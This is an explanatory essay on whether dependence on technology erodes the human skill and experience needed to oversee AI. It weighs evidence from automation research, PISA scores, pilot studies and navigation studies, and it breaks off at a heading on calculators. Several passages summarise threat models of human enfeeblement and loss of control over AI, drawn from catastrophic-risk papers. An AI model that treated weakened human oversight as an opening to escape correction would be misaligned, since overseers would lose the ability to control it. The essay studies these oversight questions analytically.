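# Does dependence on technology erode the human experience needed to oversee advanced AI?

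## What is the argument, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor it, judge whether its behaviour is acceptable, and stop or correct it when it is not. The overseer may be one person, such as a doctor who checks an AI's reading of a scan, or a team, or an institution such as a regulator. Governments and companies rely heavily on overseers. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and companies that sell chatbots tell users to check important answers.

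Some researchers think that relying on machines erodes the experience people need to oversee them. People who hand a task to a machine do it less often, know less about it at first hand, and may then be worse at telling when the machine has gone wrong. If so, oversight weakens just as AI systems take on more tasks. Psychologists raised this worry about industrial plants and cockpits in the early 1980s, and it now appears in international assessments of AI risk. The argument combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false.

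### The four claims

1. Technology reduces people's direct experience and practice.
2. That experience supplies the frames of reference by which people judge a machine's behaviour.
3. Oversight of AI depends on that judgement.
4. Nothing else, such as specialists, tools or institutions, makes up the loss.

The conclusion that dependence on technology makes human oversight fail requires all four claims to be true, so it cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true and the four are independent, the conclusion has about a 41% chance.

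The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 opinion article, describes a lawyer who used to write contracts herself but has spent two years reviewing ones that an AI system drafted. Her case can illustrate the whole argument. She gets less direct experience of drafting, meaning what someone learns by doing or meeting a thing without a device or an AI system in between. Psychologists call her new habit cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head, such as a note, a map or an AI system, to do mental work. She practises less almost by definition, but to find out whether she also gets worse, we would have to measure her unaided performance, which is how well she drafts without the tool.

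Suppose the AI system leaves out a term that protects her client if a key supplier goes bankrupt. The draft reads smoothly and nothing on the page is wrong, so to notice the gap she has to compare the draft with her sense of what such a contract normally contains. This sense of what is normal, plausible or good is her frame of reference. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people can't fully put into words and learn mainly through practice. The argument holds only if this sense comes from writing contracts and fades when she stops. Reviewing is experience too, and if reading several hundred AI drafts kept the sense just as sharp, the argument would fail at this step.

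Next, the argument requires that her judgement affect the decision. If she approves whatever she is given, oversight has already failed and her fading skill changes nothing. People who are good at the job also do this because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when evidence against it is available. The World Economic Forum article cites flight-simulator studies with error rates of around 55% in situations where the pilots could have checked the information that exposed the fault. Those were professional pilots, so the figure is evidence about misplaced trust and has little bearing on lost skill. An overseer may miss an error because she has lost the skill to spot it or because she didn't check.

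Finally, the argument holds only if no other person or safeguard catches the omission. A senior partner who still drafts contracts might catch it, as might a checklist of standard clauses or a second AI system that compares the draft with past contracts. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that help people judge AI work that is too difficult or plentiful to check alone, often with the help of other AI systems. This condition is the hardest of the four to establish because it covers every possible substitute, and it could hold for merger contracts but not for parking permits.

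Dependence can also remove the alternatives to a tool. If the firm stops training people to draft, it may reach lock-in, a state in which people keep relying on a tool because they can no longer do well without it, even if the tool's advantage shrinks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same condition in finance, medicine and infrastructure, where an organisation keeps the legal authority and the physical means to switch a system off but is unwilling to use them because it has no workable alternative. According to the paper, this outcome is avoidable because independent fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions all make an interruption less disruptive.

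The lawyer is a thought experiment. The article gives no data on lawyers.

### Narrow and broad, lost and never learned

Her case illustrates the narrow version of the argument, in which people get less practice at the task they oversee. In the broad version, people get less direct experience of life in general and so lose some of their sense of what is real, reasonable or worth wanting. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks gathered from many earlier lists, includes risks relevant to both versions. People may withdraw from human relationships into AI-mediated environments, and they may think less well on their own because they delegate creative and analytical work.

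The broad version of the argument matters most where there is no established standard for checking an AI system's output. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives the examples of life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgements, where the lack of a standard makes it hard for users even to notice overreliance. The paper also distinguishes weaker critical thinking from the slower mental arithmetic that comes with using calculators. Slower arithmetic is a minor loss because calculators are very reliable, the skill is well defined and mistakes usually do little harm. Weaker critical thinking would be more serious because people use it to evaluate every kind of information, including AI output.

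Evidence for one version of the argument gives little support to the other. A researcher can test the narrow version by taking the tool away and seeing how people do without it. The broad version would have more serious consequences if it were true, but it depends on many steps between, say, spending fewer hours with other people and judging an AI system less well, and each step needs its own evidence.

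Deskilling, the loss of a skill a person once had because a machine now does the task, differs from never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the task during the years of learning. Charles Ess, who writes on ethics and technology, calls the second "no-skilling" and extends it beyond work to virtues that people can acquire only where they have occasion to exercise them. In the law firm, the lawyer with ten years of drafting experience is at risk of deskilling, while the new trainee who has never drafted anything is at risk of never-skilling. The trainee's case is harder to detect. A researcher can compare the older lawyer with her former self, but must compare the trainee with similar trainees who learned without the tool, and in a few years there may be none. The firm, too, may not notice the missing skill until the older lawyers retire.

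### From the control room to the AI agent

Bainbridge had already made most of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers saw the human operator as unreliable and automated whatever they could, which left the operator with the tasks nobody knew how to automate. The operator also had to check that the automatic system was working and, when it wasn't, take over or call someone more experienced.

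Taking over requires skill, and Bainbridge held that skill decays without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing around the target. An operator who has only monitored for a long time may have become inexperienced, and he has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. His knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching without practice has little lasting effect. She also reported a fear of never-skilling, that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

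Bainbridge also described how operators lose their feel for what the process is doing, which happens much faster. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get this feel. Someone who must suddenly intervene lacks it, however skilled he is. Later researchers call it situation awareness, and a person can regain it in minutes, unlike skill, if the emergency leaves enough time.

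Bainbridge cited studies comparing experienced and inexperienced operators, which show that skill matters, but she gave no measurements of the same operators getting worse. One of her strongest points applies even to an operator in perfect practice. If a computer takes more factors into account than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if the company installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, there is little reason to trust his. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Discussions since then have combined the worry that operators lose skill with the separate worry that machines become too capable for people to check.

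Writers on catastrophic risk later widened the concern from the operator to humanity at large, calling it enfeeblement. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, lists "human enfeeblement" as a type of risk in which people grow physically or mentally weaker because AI systems assist them. Their weakened institutions then mismanage the hazardous technologies they inherited. The agenda proposes regularly measuring attention span, numeracy, literacy and working memory to detect any decline early.

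*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives a fuller account. In its scenario, society's problems grow faster and more complex, people hand more functions to AI systems out of convenience, and the only practical response to the resulting complications is to rely on AI even more. Eventually people have few incentives to learn, lose their know-how and their understanding of how civilisation works, and are no longer in effective control. An accompanying story begins with AI systems that draft emails. Competing firms then automate whole departments, and the economy becomes too fast for humans to follow.

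In that story, competition and speed first push people out of important decisions, and their skills fade afterwards, once there is little reason to have them. Enfeeblement makes the loss of control permanent but does not start it. The story is a scenario and offers no measurements, but its vocabulary has spread. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a definition of lost human agency that includes people "becoming cognitively enfeebled".

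Other writers applied the idea to judgement again. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) describes an organisation that uses AI for forecasts and hard decisions. Its staff lose the ability to produce such reasoning and, with it, the ability to evaluate it. Managers also spend less on independent checks because human reasoning now seems less necessary. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar loop for individuals, who take advice on money, careers and relationships from AI systems until they can no longer recognise bad advice, and so depend on the systems more.

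The sharpest statement of the argument comes from *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), which says that "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper is about AI agents, systems that carry out many steps with little human direction. Users must approve an agent's actions while pursuing their own goals, and plans, tool calls and text arrive faster than they can read them. Approval becomes routine. Users have fewer occasions to look for evidence or to doubt, and their expertise declines or never forms, so they are least prepared when a rare, serious failure occurs. The paper adds that developers who train systems on these careless approvals may make the problem worse.

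Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, which reviews other people's results and reports no new experiment. The slogan also covers two different problems, the fatigue of a long session and the slow loss of skill, and a break can cure only the fatigue. Some of the evidence, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, concerns ordinary users of AI rather than overseers. Mitchell and colleagues treat the two groups as overlapping because the user of an agent is usually also its overseer. That is fair for coding assistants, but it fits less well for a professional auditor or a regulator, who may never use the system.

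The World Economic Forum article makes the same argument more generally. It describes an "oversight paradox" in which better AI can weaken oversight, because a more capable system takes over more of the work that keeps overseers competent. It names three forces that reinforce one another: automation bias, a cycle in which reviewers lose the expertise they need to review, and laws that can guarantee reviewers the chance to intervene but not the ability to tell when they should. The article concludes that when overseers cannot do the work unaided, oversight "stops being a safeguard and becomes a signature". This assumes that people can judge only what they could do themselves, which is the most demanding form of the claim about frames of reference.

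The article cites test scores to show that the problem is urgent. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, human experts answer about 65% correctly. The best GPT-4 result was 39% in late 2023, and by 2026 the leading model scored about 94%. These scores show how much the models have improved, but they give no evidence that human ability has declined. They therefore support Bainbridge's claim that monitoring a machine that outperforms you is an impossible task better than they support the claim that people are losing experience.

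### What the international assessments conclude

The two large international assessments of 2026 are much more cautious. In the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) accept that reliance on AI may weaken critical thinking and memory in some settings. They cite evidence including a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at finding tumours unaided, but describe the research as being at an early stage. They are even more cautious about whether weaker skills lead to weaker oversight. They note that some researchers argue this, but group it with other society-wide effects that remain "highly speculative" and that nobody yet has good methods to detect or measure. "Speculative" here means that the effect is untested, not that it has been found to be small.

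The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that a country's capacity to govern AI is partly shaped by AI itself, because AI affects people's skills and how much they rely on it. The panel also finds that human oversight is not yet a measurable requirement with concrete expectations about when to intervene, what must stay reversible and who is accountable. Without an agreed measure of oversight, nobody can show that it is getting worse or that it is holding up. The panel adds that the path from individual dealings with AI to effects on a whole society "remains poorly understood". Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the two assessments and co-chairs the panel behind the other, so they are not independent.

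The evidence is thin partly because few AI researchers have looked. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences by keyword. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, ten dealt with threats to cognition and mental health, and none with deskilling. This search misses work in medicine, aviation and psychology, where researchers have studied the question for longer.

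### The main objections

Critics can attack the argument at any of its four claims, or deny that lost skill is what matters.

- People may adapt, so that the cognitive effects stay modest and fade as users learn how far to trust AI agents, much as they did with search engines.
- Machines free up time, and people may fill it with new experience that serves them as well as the old.
- Judging may not require doing, as an editor can find the fault in a novel without being able to write one.
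- A society may need only a small number of practised specialists, even if everyone else forgets the skill.
- Better explanations, activity logs and other AI systems may do the checking that unaided people no longer can.
- AI systems that reliably do what people want may need far less oversight in the first place.
- Advanced AI may outrun even the best-practised human, in which case lost skill is not the reason oversight fails.
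- Organisations can keep skills alive on purpose, as airlines do when pilots fly without the autopilot.

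## Are direct experience and basic skills declining across the population?

Reading scores among 15-year-olds in rich countries have fallen for more than a decade, and mathematics scores have dropped sharply since 2018. The evidence that people are losing direct experience of the world is much weaker. Some kinds of contact with nature have declined in some countries while other kinds have grown, and much of the other evidence is anecdotal. Both the test scores and the evidence about direct experience are relevant to the broad version of the argument, which is about experience of life in general.

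### From wildlife to screens

The phrase "extinction of experience" comes from the naturalist Robert Michael Pyle. *Extinction of experience* (Soga and Gaston, 2016) explains that he used it for people's growing separation from wild plants and animals in everyday life. Pyle worried that children who never got muddy or ran around in forests might not care if a species later died out, because they wouldn't know what they were missing. Part of his worry was that people who grow up with little wildlife may take that as normal, an effect ecologists call a shifting baseline.

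Christine Rosen, a historian at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, applies the phrase to life in general in *The Extinction of Experience* (2024). She argues that "mediating technologies" such as smartphones, algorithms and virtual reality now stand between people and the world. As a result, she says, face-to-face conversation, patience and a sense of public space are fading, and with them a shared reality. Satellite navigation, for example, turns a driver from a navigator into a spectator. When it failed in a remote part of California, she and her sons made many false starts before reaching the highway with the help of an outdated map and the signposts they remembered.

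Rosen claims that today's devices train people to mistrust their own senses and rely on technology instead. This is her most relevant claim for oversight, because an overseer with that habit would be slow to overrule a machine. She mentions weather apps that show clear skies during heavy rain because a computer makes the forecast without a local meteorologist to correct it. But anyone can catch that error by looking out of the window, so the example supports her claim only if people no longer look.

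She has the least evidence for the decline that worries her most, in young people's ability to read faces and body language. In a November 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, she said that they do this less well than earlier generations did, and added, "I can't cite data about this." She relied on conversations with people in diplomacy, business and education, who told her that they now have to teach young colleagues these skills. Employers may well have noticed a real decline, but older people have long complained about the manners of the young, and without a measurement from an earlier generation nobody can tell a real decline from the usual complaint.

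Several reviewers complained that Rosen doesn't say exactly what people are losing or how. Rothfeld (2024), in *Is digital technology leading us to the 'extinction of experience'?*, points out that Rosen defines technology with a list of devices and never says what they have in common. The harms Rosen describes also vary. Social media encourages self-promotion, workplace software lets employers spy on staff, and screens distract people from strangers who need help. Only some of these involve a loss of direct experience. Rothfeld also questions how much of this is new, since people wrote letters for centuries without seeing each other's faces, and a German tract of 1796 warned that readers were so addicted to books that they neglected their friends.

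Past false alarms don't show that the current one is false, but the complaint about precision is harder to answer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Scandal of Tech Criticism*, a sympathetic review, notes that Rosen treats her case as so obvious that formal argument seems unnecessary. Public Discourse (2024) was more favourable and found the book full of worrying facts and statistics. But those facts can't show a general decline unless someone measures a particular experience at two dates. Ecologists have done this for Pyle's original subject.

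### Contact with nature

*A global synthesis of trends in human experience of nature* (2022) is what Cazalis, Loreau and Barragan-Jason believe to be the first systematic review of whether people have less contact with nature than they used to. They screened 1,457 papers and found only 18 that measured a change over time. Eleven of these covered direct contact, such as visiting a park or seeing a wild animal, and seven covered nature in books, films and other cultural products.

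Studies of direct contact with nature have had mixed results. Visits to national parks in the United States fell by a quarter over 24 years, and people in Japan, especially children, reported seeing fewer kinds of plants and animals. A study of 280 protected areas around the world found that visits were rising in Africa, Asia and Latin America, and a survey in Singapore found no significant change in people's use of green spaces. Recreational fishing declined in Minnesota but grew rapidly in Trinidad.

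When Cazalis and colleagues pooled the studies that compared two dates, they found a small average decline of 0.18 standard deviations. The decline was far from statistically significant (P = 0.69). If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 69% of the time. Studies that followed a trend over many years were similarly inconclusive. With so few studies, the analysis could easily miss a real decline. Cazalis and colleagues concluded that many types of contact are probably declining, but that this has not been shown. In a later global synthesis cited by Pritchard et al. (2025), Soga and Gaston also found mixed changes in how connected people feel to nature.

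Pyle expected children to be harmed most, and Rosen remembers her own childhood as a time of bicycles and no parental tracking. A survey in Germany and the Czech Republic compared 31 kinds of childhood experience with nature over 120 years. Nine had become rarer, 16 had become more common and 6 showed no clear trend. Fewer children had seen a skylark, but more had seen a hedgehog, and visits to forests seemed to have increased, so generalising from one lost experience can be misleading. Meeting wildlife is different from playing outdoors without an adult, however, and these results do not show whether children have lost independence.

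The evidence for cultural products is clearer. Nature has become less common in American picture books, Disney and Pixar films, and English-language fiction and song lyrics, and the pooled decline is significant (P = 0.0007). These studies didn't measure how much nature people see on screens, which could have risen through documentaries, online videos and games. In experiments that compared real walks or views of nature with simulated ones, the simulations improved people's mood and well-being less, or not at all. So seeing more nature on screens might not make up for seeing less of it outdoors, at least for mood, though these experiments didn't test judgement.

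Cazalis and colleagues also measured opportunities for contact with nature, which have declined more consistently. Between 2000 and 2020, the average distance from people's homes to the nearest area with little human impact grew by 7%, to 9.7 kilometres. The urban share of the world's population rose from about 34% in 1960 to 56% in 2019, and tree cover in cities shrank in all but 8 of 133 countries. These trends come from where people live and how cities grow. Even if they reduce that contact, they are little evidence that dependence on machines is responsible.

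### Time on screens and with other people

Some of the most recent international figures on screen use and time spent with other people come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Every few years it tests 15-year-olds in its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) and asks them about their lives. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025.

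According to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, more students than in 2022 spent over an hour a day browsing social networks or playing video games. Fewer used digital devices to look up practical information or to create something of their own. In some countries, students also had fewer conversations with their families about school. These changes fit Rosen's account. But students' sense of belonging at school improved in 39 education systems over the same three years, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results*, and 76% of students in OECD countries now feel that they belong. That sense of belonging might be expected to suffer if young people were losing touch with one another.

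A more basic limitation is that counts of hours, including those from time-use diaries, don't show what experience people gained or lost. An hour on a phone may replace an hour with a friend, an hour of television or an hour of boredom. A teenager at home for the evening may be watching videos or learning to cook from one. To show a loss of experience, a survey would have to record both what people gave up and what they did instead.

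### Falling test scores

Test scores come closer to measuring what people can do, and researchers have fitted a formal model of society-wide skill loss to PISA results. The OECD (2026) reported that average PISA scores in its member countries fell by 28 points in reading, 22 in mathematics and only 7 in science between 2015 and 2025. Students typically gain about 20 points in a year of schooling at age 15, so the fall in reading is equivalent to more than a year of schooling. Averages in all three subjects are now the lowest the OECD has recorded.

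Countries vary widely around the averages. The table gives the OECD's estimates of the change per decade between 2015 and 2025, in points. The OECD fits a trend line through several rounds of testing, so the averages in the table differ slightly from the simple differences above. Changes of a few points may be due to chance.

| | Reading | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD average (35 countries) | −27 | −24 | −7 |
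| Iceland | −64 | −46 | −37 |
| Finland | −55 | −45 | −26 |
| Germany | −44 | −45 | −24 |
| United Kingdom | −7 | −9 | 0 |
| Japan | −7 | −3 | +5 |
| Singapore | −3 | +1 | +7 |
| Türkiye | +34 | +35 | +62 |

The United States is missing from the table because too few of its schools responded fully. As Chalkbeat (2026) reported, the OECD could not rule out bias in the American results or tell whether it would raise or lower them.

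Students' performance fell most on questions about longer texts. Between 2018 and 2022 they also did particularly badly on questions that required them to evaluate a text or combine several sources, and held up best when they only had to find one piece of information. By 2025 the decline was more even across question types, but length still accounted for much of the difficulty. This matters for oversight because someone who checks an AI system's work often has to read a long document and judge whether it is coherent.

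The share of students who rushed, giving fast and wrong answers to simple reading questions, also rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025, although the OECD's overview of the results puts the later figure at 9%. Students also report putting less effort into the test, so part of the decline may come from lower motivation rather than weaker ability.

Tiredness explains little of the decline in reading scores. The OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* compared students who took the reading test in the first hour with students who took it in the second. The OECD assigned the order at random, so the two groups should have been equally able. Second-hour readers scored more than 10 points lower on average, but the gap was no wider than in earlier years, and in most countries first-hour scores fell faster than second-hour scores. Students also did not become more likely to tick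 the same answer to contradictory questions, which is a sign of not paying attention. They may still care less about a test that has no consequences for them, and weaker motivation could harm oversight as much as weaker ability.

### Why scores fell

AI can't be the main cause of the decline in scores, because reading peaked around 2012 and science around 2009, long before chatbots became widely available in late 2022. AI might have contributed to the latest decline, since about half of the fall in reading over the decade came after 2022. Students who use AI to summarise texts, draft or do research score about 20 points lower in science than students who don't use it, but students who use AI weekly for general purposes do about as well as non-users. Weaker students may be more likely to ask AI for help with schoolwork, which would produce the same gap even if AI did no harm.

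The spread of phones matches the timing of the decline better, at least for reading. The students tested in 2025 were born around 2009 and grew up as personal devices spread. The match is weaker for mathematics, because scores stayed close to their 2003 level until 2018. Teenagers in Japan and Singapore also have phones, but their scores hardly changed. Phones may still do harm where schools or families don't counteract it, but they can't alone explain why Finland lost 55 points in reading and Singapore lost 3.

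Reading habits were also changing before the pandemic. Between 2009 and 2018, a growing share of students said they read only if they had to, and students read fewer novels, magazines and printed newspapers. Reading seems to have become less popular among their parents too. This is the closest the PISA data come to Rosen's argument, because students had less practice with long texts and then did worse on them. But the timing alone doesn't show that reading less caused the decline, and students who find reading hard may choose to read less.

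The length of school closures during the pandemic doesn't predict how much reading scores fell. Sweden kept its schools open in the spring of 2020, and its reading scores fell by about 21 points between 2022 and 2025. Costa Rica and Colombia closed their schools for around 20 weeks, but Costa Rica's scores did not change significantly and Colombia's fell by about 9 points. The pandemic may have done more damage by changing students' habits than by closing schools. Among fourth-grade students in OECD countries, the share who missed school at least once every other week rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023.

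The OECD found that changes in the student population do not explain the overall decline, although migration has changed many classrooms and principals report more refugees and more students who don't speak the language of instruction at home. Classrooms have also become harder to manage. Teachers spent 16% of class time keeping order in 2024, up from 13% in 2018. Reading scores tended to fall further in countries where the share of students reporting threats from other students rose more, with a correlation of −0.63 between the two changes. Education International's *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026) cites a lack of teachers, shorter attention spans and excessive use of AI. Education International is a federation of teachers' unions, so it has an interest in blaming a teacher shortage, though that explanation could still be correct.

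Andreas Schleicher, who directs education at the OECD, writes in *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* that the data "do not give us the answer" as to why performance is falling. He thinks several causes are working together, including screens, less reading for pleasure and more absence from school. PISA can't separate these causes because it tests a new group of students each time and doesn't assign phones or teachers at random. Its results are compatible with either a modest or a large effect of technology.

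### Literacy after school

Overseers are adults, and a weak reader at 15 may improve later. The OECD also tests adults aged 16 to 65, so it could compare people born at about the same time at three points in their lives. It started with students who were 15 in 2009, then looked at the literacy of adults born in 1992–94, first in 2011–12 and again at around age 30.

In many countries, including Japan, Germany, England, Finland and Sweden, literacy rose at each stage. In others, such as Korea, Hungary and Lithuania, it rose in early adulthood and then returned to roughly its level at 15. In Chile, Israel, Italy and Spain, it did not change significantly overall. Averages also hid losses among weaker readers. In Hungary and Korea, for example, the lowest-scoring tenth did markedly worse around 30 than in early adulthood, while the best readers maintained their scores.

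These people spent their twenties with smartphones, and in many countries they still became better readers. That counts against the idea that digital technology inevitably weakens basic skills. It doesn't show that phones are harmless, because people normally gain from further education and work and might have gained more without phones. The two tests also differ in design and setting, and the OECD compared samples from the same generation rather than following individuals. Most importantly, this generation was at school when reading scores were near their peak. The same comparison can't yet be made for the students who did so badly in 2025, because they won't be 30 until about 2040.

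### From basic skills to judging machines

A fall in the average also matters less if a few well-trained specialists do most of the overseeing. Between 2015 and 2025, the share of top performers in science stayed the same in OECD countries, while the share of low performers grew by three percentage points. In reading, the share of low performers grew by ten points and the share of top performers shrank by two. The decline has therefore affected the supply of future specialists much less than the general population. It is a greater concern for oversight by ordinary users, who have to decide whether to believe a chatbot about their health or money.

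Students may also be gaining skills that older tests do not cover. In 2025 the OECD tested computational problem-solving for the first time, including the use of modelling and programming tools and running experiments. About two-thirds of students in OECD countries reached the level it considers solid. Without earlier results, nobody can say whether students have improved, and only half of all students both reached that level and had basic skills in reading, mathematics and science. Still, students who can build and test a simple model have learned something useful for checking a machine.

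None of these series measures how well people judge a machine's output. PISA comes closest, with two questions about information in general. About 46% of students said they check their sources and trust scientific evidence more than common sense. Another 37% said they check their sources but rely on common sense, and the OECD counts them among those who may be vulnerable to misinformation. Common sense has more value in the argument about lost experience, where it is part of an overseer's frame of reference. It is enough to reject a forecast of sunshine during a downpour, but it can also lead someone to reject a correct medical result because it seems odd.

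## What happened to human skill when earlier tasks were automated?

When machines took over earlier tasks, people kept some skills and lost others, and the loss often did little harm. Airline pilots who mostly supervise an autopilot can still fly by hand, but many have trouble keeping track of where they are. Pupils who learned with calculators could generally still do sums on paper. Accountants at one firm forgot a whole procedure and found out only after their employer switched the software off. These cases are better evidence about the narrow version of the argument than national test scores are, because each involves one kind of machine and one kind of task.

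### Airline pilots

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours, 73% of those hours in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and directs it from one point to the next. Each pilot flew into Memphis, an airport new to most of them, with a co-pilot who carried out orders but gave no advice.

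To test hand-flying, the researchers removed the automation in stages. First the autopilot flew. Then the pilot moved the controls, while an automatic throttle set the power and a display called a flight director showed which way to steer. Finally the pilot flew with only the basic instruments. On arrival at the airport, pilots missed 8% of their speed targets with the autopilot on, 23% with partial automation and 15% with none, but these differences could be due to chance. The pilots almost never strayed off course. Yet only 2 of the 16 said they practised even sometimes with all these aids switched off.

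When pilots broke off a landing and climbed away, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets with partial automation but only 2 of 32 without it. This suggests a problem other than lost manual skill. After seeing similar speed errors on arrival, Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots did not fully understand how the automatic throttle behaves when the autopilot is off.

Sixteen pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer. They had to use radio beacons, a skill they had all learned in training but no longer practised. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so they remembered how to work the equipment. But four failed to set the final course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and seven misjudged the point at which they had to give up the landing. Six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed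 the exercise without a significant error. The pilots typically failed to check the chart, work out the aircraft's position and decide what had to happen next.

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of failures, then made instruments fail. In 47 of 48 cases, pilots remarked that something was wrong, but they often did not follow up. When the altimeter lagged, 5 of the 16 pilots did not compare it with the other altimeters, and all 5 strayed from their assigned altitude. When one heading indicator drifted, only 56% worked out what was wrong. Pilots whose airline refresher training sometimes included puzzling readings did no better, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

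These mental skills matter more for oversight than manual skill, because an overseer has to know what the machine should be doing and notice when it does something else. Pilots can practise them while the computer flies, by following its work and predicting its next step, but many don't seem to. When asked roughly every two minutes what they were thinking, pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the computer navigated and 5% when they navigated themselves. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Either inattention had weakened their skills over the years, or they were less attentive people in general.

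Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure a decline. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), a mathematical model of dependence on AI, nevertheless treats a 38% failure rate among pilots as a 38% loss of ability. This assumes that nearly all the pilots could once do the tasks, which is plausible but unmeasured. Better evidence of forgetting comes from a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which the simulator study was patterned on. They trained people to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. Control of the aircraft held up well, but memory for procedures deteriorated significantly.

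*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) pooled 457 reports on skills that involve movement and estimated that people lose half their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months without practice, and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. These averages are for people who stopped practicing altogether. People who supervise a machine may lose skill more slowly if supervising keeps their minds on the task.

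### Air France 447 and the safety record

The accident people most often cite as a result of lost flying skill is the crash of Air France flight 447 into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, which killed all 228 people on board. According to the final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and so did the system that normally prevents a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, stalled and fell. Valid airspeed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

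Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) write in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* that aviation researchers have identified skill erosion as a key reason for tragic crashes. The findings of the French investigators (BEA) on the crash of Air France 447 only partly fit that explanation. Neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there, which is closer to never learning a skill than to losing one. The investigators also criticised the cockpit design. The stall warning fell silent when the measured speed became very low and could start again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. Even a well-practised crew would have found that confusing, although other crews had lost their airspeed readings at cruising altitude and kept control.

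Casner and colleagues included a similar failure in their test, in which every airspeed reading was wrong. Fifteen of the 16 pilots diagnosed the problem, but 15 also slowed down until the control column shook to warn of a stall. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, as they should, but only five added power. Half the pilots resolved the problem within two warnings, and the other half needed 4 to 13.

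Air travel became far safer while pilots were handing more of their work to machines. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of being killed fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. This 39-fold improvement is the strongest evidence that automation doesn't have to end in disaster once operators lose practice. Automation was only part of the reason, because engines, collision warnings, simulators and crew training also improved. But any harm from fading skills was small compared with the gains in safety.

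Automation can make flying safer even as pilots lose skill. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without automation there are ten emergencies per million flights and pilots mishandle 5% of them, which causes 0.5 crashes. If automation cuts the emergencies to one, and pilots who are out of practice mishandle 20%, there are 0.2 crashes. Passengers are safer even though pilots are four times as likely to mishandle an emergency. The accident record therefore doesn't show that pilots kept their skills, but it does show that a loss of skill can be worth accepting when the automation is reliable enough.

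### Satellite navigation

Satellite navigation follows the same pattern, though the stakes are much lower and the data are weaker. In the most often cited study, published in 2020, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested the spatial memory of 50 regular drivers in virtual environments. Those who had used satellite navigation more over their lives did worse. Three years after the first test, the researchers retested 13 of the drivers and found that spatial memory had declined more in those who had used satellite navigation more in between. Park and colleagues give the correlation as −0.68.

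With only 13 people, that correlation is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2, a weak link, to about −0.9, an almost perfect one. A correlation also doesn't measure how much memory anyone lost. It would be the same if every driver's memory had declined only slightly, in close proportion to their use of the device. The loss of about 30% is Park and colleagues' own inference from the correlation.

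A poor memory for places could also lead people to use the device more. Heavy users did not report a worse sense of direction at the start, however, and in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, a mathematical model of how tools affect their users' abilities, Krakauer (2026) takes this as evidence that using the device causes the decline. The finding makes the reverse explanation less likely, but it doesn't rule out a third cause, such as an illness or a change of job that made someone drive on less familiar routes and remember them less well. Only an experiment that assigned people to use the device or leave it off for months could settle the question.

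The evidence about learning a new place is easier to interpret. Krakauer cites research in which travellers who followed a device's instructions learned less about a route than people who read a map or found their own way. The travellers had never known the route, so forgetting can't explain the difference. This usually matters little for a driver, because the device rarely fails, the driver can see when it has lost its signal, and a failure usually leads only to a wrong turn. It would matter more in a rescue service or on a mountain in fog.

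### Calculators in schools

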